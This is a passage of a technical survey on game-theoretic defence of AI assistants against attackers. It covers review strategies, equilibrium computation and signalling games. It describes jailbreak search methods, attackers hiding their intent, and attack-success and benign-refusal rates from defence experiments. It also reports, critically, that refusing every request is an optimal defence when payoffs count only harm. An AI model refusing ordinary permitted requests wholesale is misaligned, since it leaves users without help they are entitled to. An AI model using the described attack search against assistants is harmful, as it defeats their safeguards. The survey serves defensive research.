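If the defender reviews message 1 with probability p, its worst-case loss is 0.3p plus the larger of 1 − p and 2p. This is still smallest at p = 1/3, but the attacker's strategy changes. The defender is indifferent when 0.3 + 2(1 − q) = q, so the attacker strikes at turn 1 with probability q = 23/30, or about 0.77, instead of 2/3. The value of the game is also 23/30, the old 2/3 plus the expected loss from delay of 0.3 × 1/3. The defender's strategy changes only if the loss from delay exceeds 1. Reviewing message 1 then adds more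 loss than it can prevent, so the defender always saves its review.

In the sequence form, such a cost is a linear function cᵀx of the defender's weights x. The linear program minimises v(0) + cᵀx instead of v(0), and a first-order method adds c to the defender's gradient.

When only the attacker bears a cost, equilibria are just as easy to compute, but the guarantee is weaker. Suppose waiting costs the attacker 0.3 because it has to keep a stolen account active. The defender's best responses don't depend on this cost, so the equilibria are those of a zero-sum game in which the loss is the harm minus the attacker's cost. If the defender reviews message 1 with probability p, the attacker is indifferent between attacking in message 1 and waiting when 1 − p = 2p − 0.3, so in equilibrium p is 13/30, or about 0.43.

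The value of this zero-sum game is 17/30, or about 0.57, which bounds the harm minus the attacker's cost, not the harm itself. An attacker who doesn't mind the cost can strike late, which causes expected harm of 2 × 13/30, or about 0.87. With p = 1/3, the defender would have kept the expected harm to 2/3 against every attacker.

In 1978, Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial named a class of games strategically zero-sum. In these games, the attacker's gain and the defender's loss may differ by a positive scale factor, by terms that depend only on the defender's strategy, and by terms that depend only on the attacker's. A linear program still finds a Nash equilibrium, but if there are terms of the last kind, the equilibrium defence may no longer minimise the defender's worst-case loss.

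Intermediate rewards can also leave the equilibria unchanged. A judge may score progress towards harm after every turn, so that a learning algorithm gets feedback before the conversation ends. If each turn's reward is the change in that score, the rewards add up to the final score minus the initial one. La Malfa and colleagues prove that the equilibria stay the same as long as the initial and final scores are constants, because the total payoff of every conversation then shifts by the same amount. Other rewards can change the equilibria. In their counterexample, neither answering nor refusing affects the payoff, so every defence is optimal, but adding a bonus for answering makes answering every time the only optimal defence.

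### Nash, maximin and Stackelberg defences

Now suppose the attacker gains 1 from any harmful message that escapes review, while the defender still loses 1 if the message escapes at turn 1 and 2 if it escapes at turn 2. If the defender reviews turn 1 with probability p, an early strike gains the attacker 1 − p on average and a late one gains p, so the attacker is indifferent at p = 1/2. The defender's losses haven't changed, so the attacker must still strike early with probability 2/3 to keep the defender indifferent. In this Nash equilibrium, the defender loses 2/3 on average.

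The worst-case loss of the Nash defence is 1, which occurs when the attacker always waits. Always waiting gains the attacker 1/2, the same as its equilibrium strategy, so the attacker has no reason to avoid it.

The maximin defence maximises the defender's minimum payoff, which is the same as minimising its worst-case loss, and does not depend on the attacker's payoffs. This defence is still p = 1/3, with a loss of 2/3 against every attacker. The attacker's equilibrium strategy makes the defender indifferent between all values of p, including 1/3, so the Nash defence also loses 2/3 against that strategy. Against other attacker strategies, the Nash defence can do worse than the maximin defence.

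In a Stackelberg defence, the defender commits to p and announces it, and the attacker then chooses its best response. If p is 0.49, the attacker gains 0.51 by striking early and 0.49 by striking late, so it strikes early and the defender loses only 0.51. At p = 1/2, the attacker is indifferent, and the defender loses 1/2 from an early strike or 1 from a late one. The usual definition of a Stackelberg equilibrium breaks this tie in the defender's favour, which is reasonable here because the defender can get as close to a loss of 1/2 as it likes by choosing p just below 1/2. With ties broken this way, the best commitment is never worse for the defender than a Nash equilibrium, because the defender could always commit to its Nash strategy.

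| Defence | Probability of reviewing message 1 | Assumption about the attacker | Loss if the assumption holds | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1/2 | It plays its part of the same equilibrium | 2/3 | 1 |
| Maximin | 1/3 | None | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Stackelberg | just under 1/2 | It knows the defender's probabilities and maximises the gains in the model | about 1/2 | about 1 |

The Stackelberg defence requires the defender to know the attacker's payoffs precisely. Suppose the attacker gains 1.05 from a late success instead of the 1 assumed in the model. If p = 0.49, its expected gain is 0.5145 from striking late and 0.51 from striking early. It therefore waits, and the defender's expected loss rises from 0.51 to 0.98. Choosing p = 0.45 gives the defender some protection. Its expected loss is then 0.55 in the model, up from 0.51, but the attacker waits only if it values a late success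 at least 22% more than an early one. If the defender knows even less about what attackers want, the maximin defence is safer.

### How hard these defences are to compute

The maximin defence requires only the defender's payoffs, so the linear program and the first-order methods for zero-sum games still find it. The other two defences depend on the attacker's payoffs and can be much harder to compute.

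The flat-fee game is easy to solve because it is strategically zero-sum. Its attacker has the same preferences as one who gains the full harm but loses 0.5 by waiting, since 1 − p = 2p − 0.5 also gives p = 1/2. But in the three-message game with losses of 1, 1 and 2 and hidden reviews, no combination of rescaling and one-player costs makes the game zero-sum if every unreviewed strike gains the attacker 1.

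The sequence form can still describe a two-player non-zero-sum game, with a separate payoff matrix for each player. But linear programming no longer ensures that only sequences as good as their alternatives get positive weight. The solver has to require that each sequence's weight times its shortfall from the best alternative is zero, and this condition isn't linear because it multiplies two unknowns. Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel showed in 1996 that Carlton Lemke's pivoting algorithm solves the resulting problem, but it can take exponentially many steps.

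There is strong evidence that no method is fast on all games that aren't zero-sum. An equilibrium always exists, but finding one can be hard. In 1994 Christos Papadimitriou defined PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution because a path that starts somewhere in a finite graph must also end somewhere, though the graph can be exponentially large. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in the class, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended this to two players in 2006. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem. Chen, Deng and Shang-Hua Teng showed that the difficulty remains even if the allowed error only has to shrink polynomially with the size of the game. These results apply to dialogue games too, because any payoff table can be turned into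 a two-move tree in which the second player doesn't see the first move.

Finding one equilibrium may also not be enough, because the defender's loss can differ between equilibria of a general-sum game. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved in 1989 that it is NP-hard to determine whether a game has an equilibrium that gives a player at least a given payoff.

A Stackelberg defence is easier to compute if the game is small enough to write as a table. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 that it can be found by solving one linear program per attacker plan. Each program finds the defender's best commitment among those that make that plan a best response for the attacker, and the defender picks the best of the results. In the flat-fee game, the program for an early strike gives a loss of 1/2 and the one for a late strike gives a loss of 1, so the defender chooses the commitment from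 the early-strike program.

A dialogue has too many attacker plans for this approach. With three prompts and two responses per turn, the attacker has about 14 million plans over four turns, even after merging equivalent ones. Joshua Letchford and Conitzer proved in 2010 that finding the best commitment in an extensive-form game with imperfect information is NP-hard.

In 2011, Dmytro Korzhyk and colleagues identified an important exception: security games, in which the defender covers some targets and the attacker strikes one. The payoffs depend only on which target the attacker strikes and whether the defender covers it. Coverage helps the defender and hurts the attacker. In these games, the defender's Nash strategies are the ones that minimise the attacker's largest gain. If a resource that can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of it, every Stackelberg defence is also a Nash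 defence. The defender can then use the Stackelberg defence without knowing whether the attacker has observed its strategy.

The one-review game fits this description, with messages as targets, which is why the Nash and Stackelberg defences coincided at p = 1/2. In the three-message version with a flat fee, both defences review each message with probability 1/3. The defender loses 4/5 in the Nash equilibrium and 2/3 under commitment, but its worst-case loss is 4/3. The maximin defence would limit the worst-case loss to 4/5.

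The coincidence can fail when the attacker strikes several targets. The result also doesn't cover attacks that combine several harmless answers into something harmful, because the loss from one answer then depends on the others.

### What no-regret play converges to

A low-regret learner still gets some protection without zero-sum payoffs. Let D(x, y) be the defender's own loss, v the loss its maximin defence guarantees, and ȳ the attacker's average strategy. If the defender's average regret is at most ε, then

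average loss ≤ min over x of D(x, ȳ) + ε ≤ v + ε.

The bound doesn't involve the attacker's payoffs. But it covers a defender who keeps learning, and a developer usually wants to stop training and deploy a fixed strategy. In a zero-sum game, small regrets also bound the worst-case loss of the defender's average strategy, because the players' losses and gains cancel. That guarantee no longer holds when they don't cancel.

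In the flat-fee game, for example, if both players run CFR, their average strategies approach the Nash equilibrium because the game is strategically zero-sum. In the limit, the defender's average loss during play is at most 2/3. But if the developer then deploys the defender's average strategy, which reviews message 1 about half the time, an attacker who always waits causes a loss of about 1.

In a general-sum game, low regret instead leads to correlated outcomes. These are probability distributions over pairs of strategies, such as the record of which strategies the two players used in the same rounds. We can imagine a mediator who draws a pair from the record and recommends to each player its own part. The outcome is an equilibrium if neither player gains by deviating from the recommendations. Pollatos and Marchesi (2026), in *Breaking the Square-Root Barrier for Linear Swap Regret in Polyhedral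 Games*, describe how the type of regret determines which deviations the outcome rules out:

| Regret | Deviations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| External | Switching to one fixed strategy | Coarse correlated equilibrium |
| Trigger | Switching to a fixed continuation after a particular recommendation | Extensive-form correlated equilibrium |
| Linear | Applying any linear transformation to the recommended strategy | Linear correlated equilibrium |
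| Swap | Replacing each complete plan with any other plan | Correlated equilibrium |

The zero-sum guarantee uses external regret. Other types of regret rule out more deviations but are harder to minimise. Pollatos and Marchesi prove that in extensive-form games with perfect recall, all n players can keep their linear regret to order n²M⁴ log T over T rounds of self-play, where M is the largest number of complete sequences any player has. In the two-turn dialogue, M is 36, so n²M⁴ is about 6.7 million. Even if the hidden constant is 1, the bound on average regret falls below 0.01 only after about 16 billion rounds. Swap regret is even harder to minimise, and in some extensive-form games it can take more than polynomially many rounds to make it small on average.

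One example shows why the choice of deviations matters when a player has a hidden type. A student, who is either good or bad, sends one of two signals to a professor, who accepts or rejects the student. The mediator draws one of four equally likely plans. In each, the professor accepts only the signal that the mediator recommends to good students. A bad student's recommendation matches that signal half the time, so neither following it nor switching signals helps, and trigger regret is zero. But a linear deviation lets a bad student ask what the mediator would have recommended to a good one. The bad student is then always accepted, which raises the expected payoff from 3.5 to 5 per round. A malicious user who can find out how a harmless user would write has the same advantage.

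A correlated outcome does not by itself protect a deployed assistant, because the assistant and a new attacker don't share a mediator, and the attacker need not follow the recorded pattern. The same problem arises for language models trained by self-play with non-zero-sum rewards.

### First-order methods in signalling games

*On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler, 2026) studies whether the strategies themselves converge in about the smallest dialogue that has a hidden type. A sender learns its type and sends a signal, and a receiver updates its beliefs about the type by Bayes' rule and acts. Sahitaj et al. write that, to their knowledge, earlier research on last-iterate convergence in extensive-form games covers only the zero-sum case.

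Proofs of convergence often rely on the Minty condition, which requires that the players' combined gradients never point away from the equilibrium. Sahitaj and colleagues show that this condition can fail in a simple game. There are two equally likely types, and the receiver gets 1 for guessing the type. The sender gets 1.5 for an honest signal, plus 1 if the receiver guesses correctly. Honesty is always best for the sender, so in the only equilibrium the sender signals honestly and the receiver believes the signal.

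Now suppose both types lie and the receiver correctly decodes the lies. Each type would gain 0.5 by becoming honest, which creates a total pull of 1 towards the equilibrium. For each signal, the receiver would lose 1 by taking it at face value, which creates a total pull of 2 away from the equilibrium. The combined gradient therefore points away from the equilibrium, even though the sender has a dominant strategy.

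Convergence near an equilibrium is easier to establish. An equilibrium is strict if every alternative move is strictly worse. Sahitaj and colleagues prove that when the sender uses every signal with positive probability, the strict equilibria are exactly those with a neighbourhood where the gradients point inwards. Mirror descent therefore converges to a strict equilibrium if it starts close enough. In the example, their formula guarantees this only if the four probabilities of a wrong move (one for each type and one for each signal) add up to less than 1/16.

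Strict equilibria are deterministic, so this theorem doesn't help when the defender needs to randomise. Sahitaj and colleagues also tested four algorithms on seven kinds of signalling game, with 50 runs per setting. When the equilibrium was unique and deterministic, all four found it in nearly every run. In the game whose only equilibrium is mixed, projected gradient ascent, mirror ascent and PPO never ended near it. Optimistic mirror ascent always did, taking a median of 70 rounds from starting points across the whole strategy space. The tests measured final strategies rather than averages, and final strategies can also cycle in zero-sum games, so the failures don't show that general-sum payoffs caused the problem.

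The paper's global guarantee covers the averages of play in what it calls honest-signalling games, when the players use algorithms that minimise a version of trigger regret. The guarantee assumes that every type strictly prefers its truthful signal whatever the receiver does. A malicious user who benefits from passing as harmless violates that assumption.

### Why refusing everything can be optimal

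A developer could try to avoid these difficulties by counting only harm, which makes the game zero-sum, but the solution may be useless if the assistant can refuse any request. La Malfa and colleagues prove this, assuming that a conversation in which the assistant refuses every request is never harmful.

Refusing everything is part of a Nash equilibrium. A defender that always refuses has a loss of 0 against every attacker, and the loss is never negative, so no defence can do better and the value of the game is 0. Every attack gains 0 against this defender, so every attacker strategy is a best response. The saddle-point gap is therefore 0, and a solver would report a perfect solution.

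Other defences may also have a loss of 0, and some may be helpful, but the payoffs don't rank the helpful ones higher. La Malfa and colleagues propose treating helpfulness, scored between 0 and 1 for each conversation, as a second objective. The developer considers only defences that never allow harm, whatever the attacker does, and chooses the one that maximises expected helpfulness to the benign user it serves worst.

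For a defender with perfect recall, this is again a linear program. Benign users don't try to defeat the defender, so we can treat their messages as following fixed probabilities, and the expected helpfulness to each type of benign user is a linear function of the defender's weights. Write h(k)ᵀx for the helpfulness to type k. The program is

maximise t subject to h(k)ᵀx ≥ t for every benign type k, v(0) ≤ δ, Ex = e, x ≥ 0 and Fᵀv − Aᵀx ≥ 0.

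The last three constraints come from the original program, and v(0) still bounds the probability of harm. Setting δ = 0 gives the problem that La Malfa and colleagues define, and a larger δ allows some risk in return for more help.

A developer could instead add a penalty for lost helpfulness, with weight λ, to the loss. The penalty depends only on the defender's strategy, like the delay in the one-review game, so the game stays strategically zero-sum. But a small change in λ can change the best strategy abruptly. Suppose benign and malicious users send an identical request, and the assistant answers it with probability a. The answer is worth 1 to the benign user and causes a harm of 1 if the user is malicious. The worst-case loss is then a + λ(1 − a), so the assistant should always refuse if λ is below 1 and always answer if λ is above 1. If the developer limits harm to δ = 0.05 instead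 of using a penalty, the assistant answers 5% of the time, and with δ = 0 it never answers.

La Malfa and colleagues also describe a defence that solves their constrained problem under certain conditions. The defender reads the latest prompt and a running summary of the conversation. It refuses whenever answering now could lead to harm even if it refused every later prompt, and otherwise gives the most helpful answer. The summary must keep enough information to tell these cases apart.

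The optimality proof compares this defence with any other harmless one, turn by turn. It assumes that whenever a benign user reaches a risky point, a malicious user could reach a point that looks identical to the defender and turn any answer into harm. Answering there with any positive probability would allow harm with at least that probability, so every harmless defence must refuse. At safe points, this defence gives the best possible answer.

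This argument also requires that helpfulness adds up across turns, that the same scoring rule applies to every benign user, and that benign users choose their prompts in advance. Real conversations often violate these conditions. An assistant may ask a clarifying question that is little use by itself but makes the next answer much better, and users usually adapt their next message to the reply.

Experiments by La Malfa and colleagues with trained language models also show the trade-off. On WildJailbreak, a public collection of test prompts, training a defender based on Qwen3.6 reduced the success rate of attacks from 15.4% to 7.3%, while refusals of benign prompts rose from 1.4% to 6.7%. For a defender based on Gemma 4, attack success fell from 42.1% to 36.2%, while benign refusals rose by more percentage points, from 0.1% to 10.6%. Neither defender ended up refusing everything, but measuring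 only attack success would have overstated the improvement.

### A Stackelberg model of jailbreak defence

*Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) models jailbreaking, using prompts to get around a language model's safety measures, as a Stackelberg game. In each round, the defender accepts, rejects or redirects a prompt, and the attacker sees the response before writing the next prompt. Both players know the whole history, so the game has perfect information. The solution works backwards from the last round, with the defender choosing the response that leaves it best off after the attacker's best reply.

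A jailbreak gives the attacker 1 and the defender −1, and every other outcome gives both players 0, so the game is zero-sum despite the Stackelberg framing. The defender loses nothing by rejecting a prompt, so the argument by La Malfa and colleagues applies here too, and rejecting every prompt is an optimal defence. This equilibrium defence is obvious without any search. Han and Zhu describe the full equilibrium as intractable because the space of prompts is unbounded, which is true of exploring the tree but not of finding this defence.

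They replace the full equilibrium with a local condition. Suppose the defender has blocked the current prompt. The game is in a local ε-equilibrium if

average success of nearby prompts ≤ ε,

where the average is over a chosen distribution of variations on the current conversation. A Nash equilibrium would instead require the *best* deviation to gain at most ε. If exactly one of 1,000 equally likely variations works, the average is 0.001 and the local condition holds with ε = 0.001. An attacker who finds the working variation succeeds every time.

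The condition limits blind search, since an attacker who tries k variations drawn from the same distribution succeeds with probability at most kε. But the condition doesn't limit an attacker who searches more cleverly or starts from a very different prompt. It also doesn't measure helpfulness, so a defender who blocks everything satisfies it with ε = 0.

Han and Zhu's defence, the Purple Agent, simulates an attacker with a method from robot motion planning. The method grows a tree of prompts by repeatedly sampling a new prompt, finding the most similar one already in the tree and writing a variation between the two. The agent stores prompts that caused jailbreaks in the actual conversation or in simulated follow-ups, and blocks any new prompt very similar to a stored one.

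Tests of the defence covered several language models, with five runs per setting. In 200 rounds against DeepSeek-V3, an attacker that concentrated on promising branches achieved an average of 79.0 jailbreaks without the defence and 39.4 with it. The average for a simpler search fell from 54.4 to 13.3. The improvement was smaller on Llama-3.1-70B, where the stronger attacker's total in 100 rounds fell from 33.8 to 27.2.

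These are substantial reductions for DeepSeek-V3, but the stronger attacker still succeeded in about one round in five, which is hard to reconcile with a small ε throughout the search. Han and Zhu's evidence for a local equilibrium is a two-dimensional plot in which the remaining jailbreaks appear as isolated points rather than dense clusters. The plot contains only jailbreaks the search found, so it can't rule out others nearby. They also infer that the defence doesn't interfere much with ordinary use, because there were only about 19 blocks per run. But every prompt in these runs came from the simulated attacker, so the experiment didn't measure how often the defence would block a harmless user.

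## What does it cost the defender not to know the attacker's intent?

In the one-review game, the defender loses 2/3 only because it doesn't know which message is harmful. If it knew, it would review that message and lose nothing. Information is worth the amount by which it lowers the value of the game, so full knowledge of the attacker's plan is worth 2/3 per conversation. Most real defenders have something less reliable, such as a classifier that is right more often than not.

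### A noisy alarm

Suppose an alarm checks message 1 before the defender decides whether to review it. The alarm goes off with probability 3/4 if the message is harmful and 1/4 if it is harmless. Let a be the probability that the defender reviews message 1 after an alarm, and b the probability that it does so without one. The expected losses are

early strike: 1 − (3a + b)/4

late strike: 2 × (a + 3b)/4.

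Raising a by 0.1 lowers the first loss by 0.075 and raises the second by 0.05. Raising b by 0.1 lowers the first by only 0.025 and raises the second by 0.15. The defender should therefore review message 1 without an alarm only if it already reviews after every alarm and needs more protection against early strikes. With b = 0, the two losses are equal when 1 − 3a/4 = a/2, which gives a = 4/5 and a loss of 2/5.

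If the attacker strikes early with probability 2/5, no defence has an expected loss below 2/5. The defender loses 2/5 on average by always saving its review, or by reviewing message 1 exactly when the alarm goes off. It loses 6/5 on average by always reviewing message 1, or by reviewing it only when the alarm is silent. The value of the game is therefore 2/5, and the alarm reduces the defender's expected loss by 2/3 − 2/5 = 4/15.

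The defender still has to randomise. If it reviewed after every alarm, a late strike would cause a loss of 1/2, because a false alarm would use up the review a quarter of the time.

More generally, if the alarm is right with probability s on both kinds of message, the defender reviews after an alarm with probability 1/(2 − s), and the value is (2 − 2s)/(2 − s):

| Accuracy of the alarm | Probability of reviewing after an alarm | Expected loss |
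|---|---|---|
| 50% (useless) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 75% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 0.18 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 |

Extra information can't raise the defender's loss in a zero-sum game, because the defender can ignore it. But the loss can rise if the defender relies on information that is less accurate than the model assumes. Suppose the attacker finds a wording for harmful messages that sets off the 75% alarm only a quarter of the time. A defender who still follows the 4/5 rule loses 1 − 1/4 × 4/5 = 4/5 to an early strike, more than it would have lost without an alarm.

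### What a message reveals

The defender's belief is the probability it assigns to each thing it cannot see, such as the user's type. Bayes' rule updates this belief after each message. In the form that Sahitaj and colleagues use for signalling games, if π(θ) is the prior probability of type θ and q(s | θ) is the probability that this type sends message s, then

belief in θ after s = π(θ) q(s | θ) / Σ over types θ′ of π(θ′) q(s | θ′).

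The probabilities q(s | θ) are the sender's strategy, so a message's value as evidence depends on who would have sent it.

Suppose 1% of the users who write to the bank are thieves and the rest are account owners. If 90% of thieves and 30% of owners start by asking which details the bank needs, this question raises the probability that a user is a thief from 1% to about 3%. If thieves learn this and ask only as often as owners do, the probability stays at 1%. A classifier trained on last year's conversations has learned how often thieves asked such questions last year, but thieves can change how often they ask.

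Economists call an equilibrium separating if each type sends a message that no other type sends, so that the message identifies the type, and pooling if all types send the same message, which then reveals nothing. In a semi-separating equilibrium, the message gives some information about the type but doesn't always identify it, and the alarm game has a similar structure. In equilibrium, the attacker strikes early with probability 2/5. After an alarm, the probability that message 1 is harmful rises to 2/3, at which point reviewing it and saving the review are equally good for the defender. Without an alarm, the probability falls to 2/11, and the defender saves the review.

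Bayes' rule leaves the posterior undefined after a message that no type would send, because the denominator is zero. A defender who plans only for expected messages could respond badly to one. The linear program avoids this problem because its inequalities cover every attacker sequence, including those with zero weight in equilibrium.

Sequence-form solvers don't need to compute beliefs explicitly. The probabilities in the defender's gradient Ay give the numerator of Bayes' rule. The denominator is the same for every move at an information set, so omitting it doesn't change which move is best.

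### A known prior or a worst-case type

Suppose an attacker wants one of two items from an assistant. The attacker asks for one item, and the assistant protects one without seeing the request. The attacker gains 1 if it asks for the item it wants and that item is unprotected.

If nine attackers in ten want item 1, the assistant minimises its expected loss by always protecting item 1. It loses 1/10 on average, but an attacker who wants item 2 always succeeds. The 1/10 is an average over attacker types, so it depends on the prior being right. If only half of all attackers want item 1, the same defence loses 1/2 on average.

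The alternative is to limit the loss from every type. Protecting each item with probability 1/2 limits the loss from either type to 1/2, whatever their proportions, but if the prior was right, this is five times the loss of the first defence. La Malfa and colleagues take this worst-case approach for malicious types, and point out that a defence that never fails against any malicious type also never fails under any prior. A bound on the average loss is much weaker for rare types. If the average loss is at most ε and losses are never negative, a type with probability p can still cause a loss of up to ε/p.

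*Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025), a paper on planning when several models of the environment are possible, similarly values a policy by its expected reward in the worst case.

By the minimax theorem, the worst-case value equals the game's highest value under any prior. If p is the probability that the attacker wants item 1, the value of the one-turn item game is the smaller of p and 1 − p, which peaks at 1/2 when p = 1/2. Solving the game for this prior can still produce a defence that does badly in the worst case. Every defence loses 1/2 on average when p = 1/2, so the solver might return the one that always protects item 1, which always loses to an attacker who wants item 2. A developer can avoid this by letting the attacker choose its type inside the game.

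*A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models attackers who hide harmful requests behind innocent-looking ones. The version for the ICML machine-learning conference is titled *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Attacks on Large Language Models via Compositional Skills*. The defender divides a limited amount of effort among combinations of intent and disguise. The basic result assumes that effort on one combination doesn't help against any other. At equilibrium, the defender puts all its effort into the most likely intent and spreads it evenly over the disguises. The attacker's success rate rises with the number of disguises and is highest when all intents are equally likely.

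This defence minimises the average success rate but does nothing to stop any intent except the most likely one. A defender who wanted to limit the worst case would also spread the budget over the intents. This would hold each intent to the success rate that Wu and colleagues derive for equally likely intents.

Their result is pessimistic partly because of its assumptions. The defender does better if learning to recognise one disguise helps it recognise others, as it can in their more general model. The basic game also counts every request that gets past the defender as a full success, but Wu and colleagues note that extra layers of disguise can make the answer less useful to the attacker.

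### Using a secret gives it away

When the game lasts many turns, an attacker with a secret objective also has to consider what its requests reveal. In the 1960s, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied this problem in repeated zero-sum games where only one player knows which game they are playing. Renault (2018) introduces the field with elementary examples with two possible states. One standard example is the repeated item game.

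The attacker wants either item 1 or item 2, with equal probability, throughout the game. At each turn it requests one item while the assistant protects one. The attacker sees which item the assistant protected. The assistant sees the request but not whether the attacker gained anything, since that would reveal which item the attacker wants.

In a one-turn conversation, the attacker asks for the item it wants and gains 1/2 on average. If it does the same in a long conversation, its first request reveals its objective and the assistant protects that item from then on, so the attacker's total gain is still 1/2. If it instead asks for a random item at each turn, and the assistant protects each item equally often, it asks for the right item half the time and finds it unprotected on half of those turns. It then gains 1/4 per turn on average for as long as the conversation lasts. Gilpin and Sandholm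 (2008), in *Solving two-person zero-sum repeated games of incomplete information*, describe this as a trade-off between exploiting information for a short-term gain and concealing it to keep a long-term advantage.

Suppose there are two turns, and at turn 1 the attacker asks for the item it wants with probability s, where s is at least 1/2. It gains s/2 on that turn. The assistant then believes with probability s that the attacker wants the item it asked for, so it protects that item, and the attacker gains 1 − s on the last turn. The total, 1 − s/2, is largest at s = 1/2. The attacker should therefore reveal nothing at turn 1 and ask for what it wants at turn 2, when the assistant has no later turn in which to use what it learns. This gains 3/4 in total, or 3/8 per turn. Over three turns, revealing nothing until the last turn gains 1/3 per turn, which is also the best possible. Over T turns,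 it gains 1/4 + 1/(4T) per turn, which approaches 1/4 as T grows.

Updating a belief by Bayes' rule isn't enough for the assistant to hold the attacker to 1/4. Suppose the assistant assumes that the attacker follows its long-run equilibrium strategy and asks at random. Under that assumption, requests contain no information, so the belief stays at 1/2 and the assistant keeps protecting a random item each turn. An attacker who always asks for what it wants then gains 1/2 per turn.

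Aumann and Maschler's defence does not require the assistant to know the attacker's strategy. It uses David Blackwell's theorem on games with several payoffs at once. From the requests and its own choices, the assistant computes two running averages, one for what an attacker wanting item 1 would have gained so far and one for item 2. It protects each item with probability proportional to the amount by which that item's average exceeds 1/4, and chooses freely if neither average does. In the long run, this holds both types to an average of at most 1/4 per turn, whatever they do, so in this example the guarantee also covers the worst-case type.

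### The concavification theorem

Aumann and Maschler's general result starts from a simpler game in which the attacker doesn't know its own objective. Let p be the prior over types, and let u(p) be the value of this non-revealing game. In the item game, with p now the probability that the attacker wants item 1, u(p) = p(1 − p), which is 1/4 at p = 1/2. The concavification of u, written cav u, is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. The theorem states that the infinitely repeated game, with the long-run average as its payoff, has the value

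V(p) = (cav u)(p).

Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) recall in *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* that this is also the limit of the values of the finite games as the games get longer.

Concavity matters because the attacker can reveal part of its secret. In another example game, hiding is worth 0 to the attacker when the defender assigns type 1 a probability of 0, 1/2 or 1, and worth 1 when that probability is 1/4 or 3/4. The prior is 1/2, so the attacker gains 0 whether it reveals nothing or everything. But it can open with one of two harmless messages, choosing the first with probability 3/4 if it is type 1 and 1/4 if it is type 2. This moves the defender's probability for type 1 to 3/4 after the first message and to 1/4 after the second. From then on the attacker reveals nothing more and gains 1 per turn.

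Whatever the attacker does, the defender's possible updated beliefs average to its current belief p. By revealing part of what it knows, the attacker can therefore achieve any average of values of u at beliefs that average to p, and the best such average is (cav u)(p). In the item game u is already concave, so revealing anything lowers the attacker's long-run gain.

The attacker can't do better than this because the defender's belief about its intent stays the same on average, and such a belief must eventually settle down. Once the belief has almost stopped changing, the attacker is playing nearly as if it had no secret. Castellon Koltun and colleagues prove that an attacker needs to reveal information only once, at the start, to get the most it can guarantee. Their theorem covers a broad class of payoffs that depend only on long-run behaviour, so changing finitely many turns doesn't affect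 the payoff. But for some payoffs in that class, the game has no value, because the attacker can't guarantee as much as the defender must concede.

Neither theorem covers harm that needs to happen only once, and such harm calls for a different defence. Suppose the attacker in the item game needs only one success. If the assistant redraws the item it protects at every turn, an attacker who asks at random succeeds within ten turns with probability 1 − (3/4)^10, or 94%. If the assistant instead draws one item at the start and protects it throughout the conversation, each type of attacker succeeds with probability at most 1/2, however long the conversation lasts. No defence can do better on average, because the attacker can succeed with probability 1/2 at the first turn by asking for the item it wants.

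The theorem also assumes that the objective is fixed and that only the attacker has a secret. *The value of Markov Chain Games with incomplete information on both sides* (2012) reports that Jérôme Renault extended the one-sided result to objectives that change randomly over time. Aumann and Maschler showed that if both players have secrets, the infinitely repeated game may have no value, although a finite dialogue still has one.

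### Working with beliefs instead of the whole tree

A twenty-turn item game has 2 × 4^20, or about 2.2 trillion, complete histories, but the two-turn calculation above needed only one number from turn 1, the assistant's belief. Solvers for one-sided partially observable stochastic games also use the belief in place of the full history.

A stochastic game moves between a finite number of states, and both players' choices affect the losses and the next state. "One-sided" means the attacker sees the state and everything that has happened, while the defender sees only its own moves and an observation at each turn, such as a message or an alarm. The game has no fixed end, but each turn's loss is weighted by a discount factor γ relative to the turn before, so later turns count for less. We can also read γ as the probability that the conversation continues after each turn.

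Horák, Bošanský and Pěchouček (2017), in *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, gave the first algorithm for this whole class with a guarantee of near-optimal strategies. It relies on a simple property of the value. If the defender fixes its strategy, an attacker who knows the state can choose its best response for each state separately. The expected loss is then the average of the losses in each state, weighted by the defender's initial belief, so it is linear in that belief. The defender chooses the strategy with the smallest loss, and the smallest of several linear functions is concave. (Horák and colleagues use rewards instead of losses, so their value function is convex.)

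The value V(b) at belief b satisfies the equation

V(b) = min over x of max over y of [expected loss this turn + γ × expected V(updated belief)],

where x and y are the players' strategies for this turn. The updated belief depends on y, so the attacker has to weigh an immediate gain against what it reveals. Starting from any guess for V and applying the right-hand side repeatedly reduces the largest error by at least a factor of γ each time.

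Doing this for every possible belief would take too long, so the algorithm keeps an upper and a lower bound on the loss and improves them at selected beliefs. The upper bound comes from actual defender strategies, and the lower bound starts from a game in which the defender sees everything. The algorithm simulates play from the initial belief, following the observation that contributes most to the gap between the bounds, then tightens both bounds at the visited beliefs in reverse order. It stops when the bounds at the initial belief are within ε of each other. Each update has to cover a small neighbourhood of beliefs, because the attacker can steer the defender towards a slightly different belief where the bounds are still loose.

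The algorithm stores each defender strategy as a list of worst-case losses, one per state, with instructions for what to play after each observation. The defender can follow these instructions without knowing which strategy the attacker is using, so it avoids the mistake from the item game, where the assistant relied on a belief based on the wrong attacker.

Horák and colleagues tested the algorithm on games played on graphs, with γ = 0.95 and a target gap of 1 on a scale of 100. Running time depended on more than the number of states. The algorithm solved an intrusion game with 4,656 states in under 27 minutes, but a smaller one with 964 states took 3.5 hours because the defender had fewer units, which were harder to coordinate. In patrolling games, a guard doesn't know whether an attack has begun and must reach the target before the attack succeeds. In the hardest setting, the algorithm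 reached a gap of 1 within ten hours in only 60% of cases. It can also handle patrolling games with false and missed alarms, much like the alarm in the one-review game.

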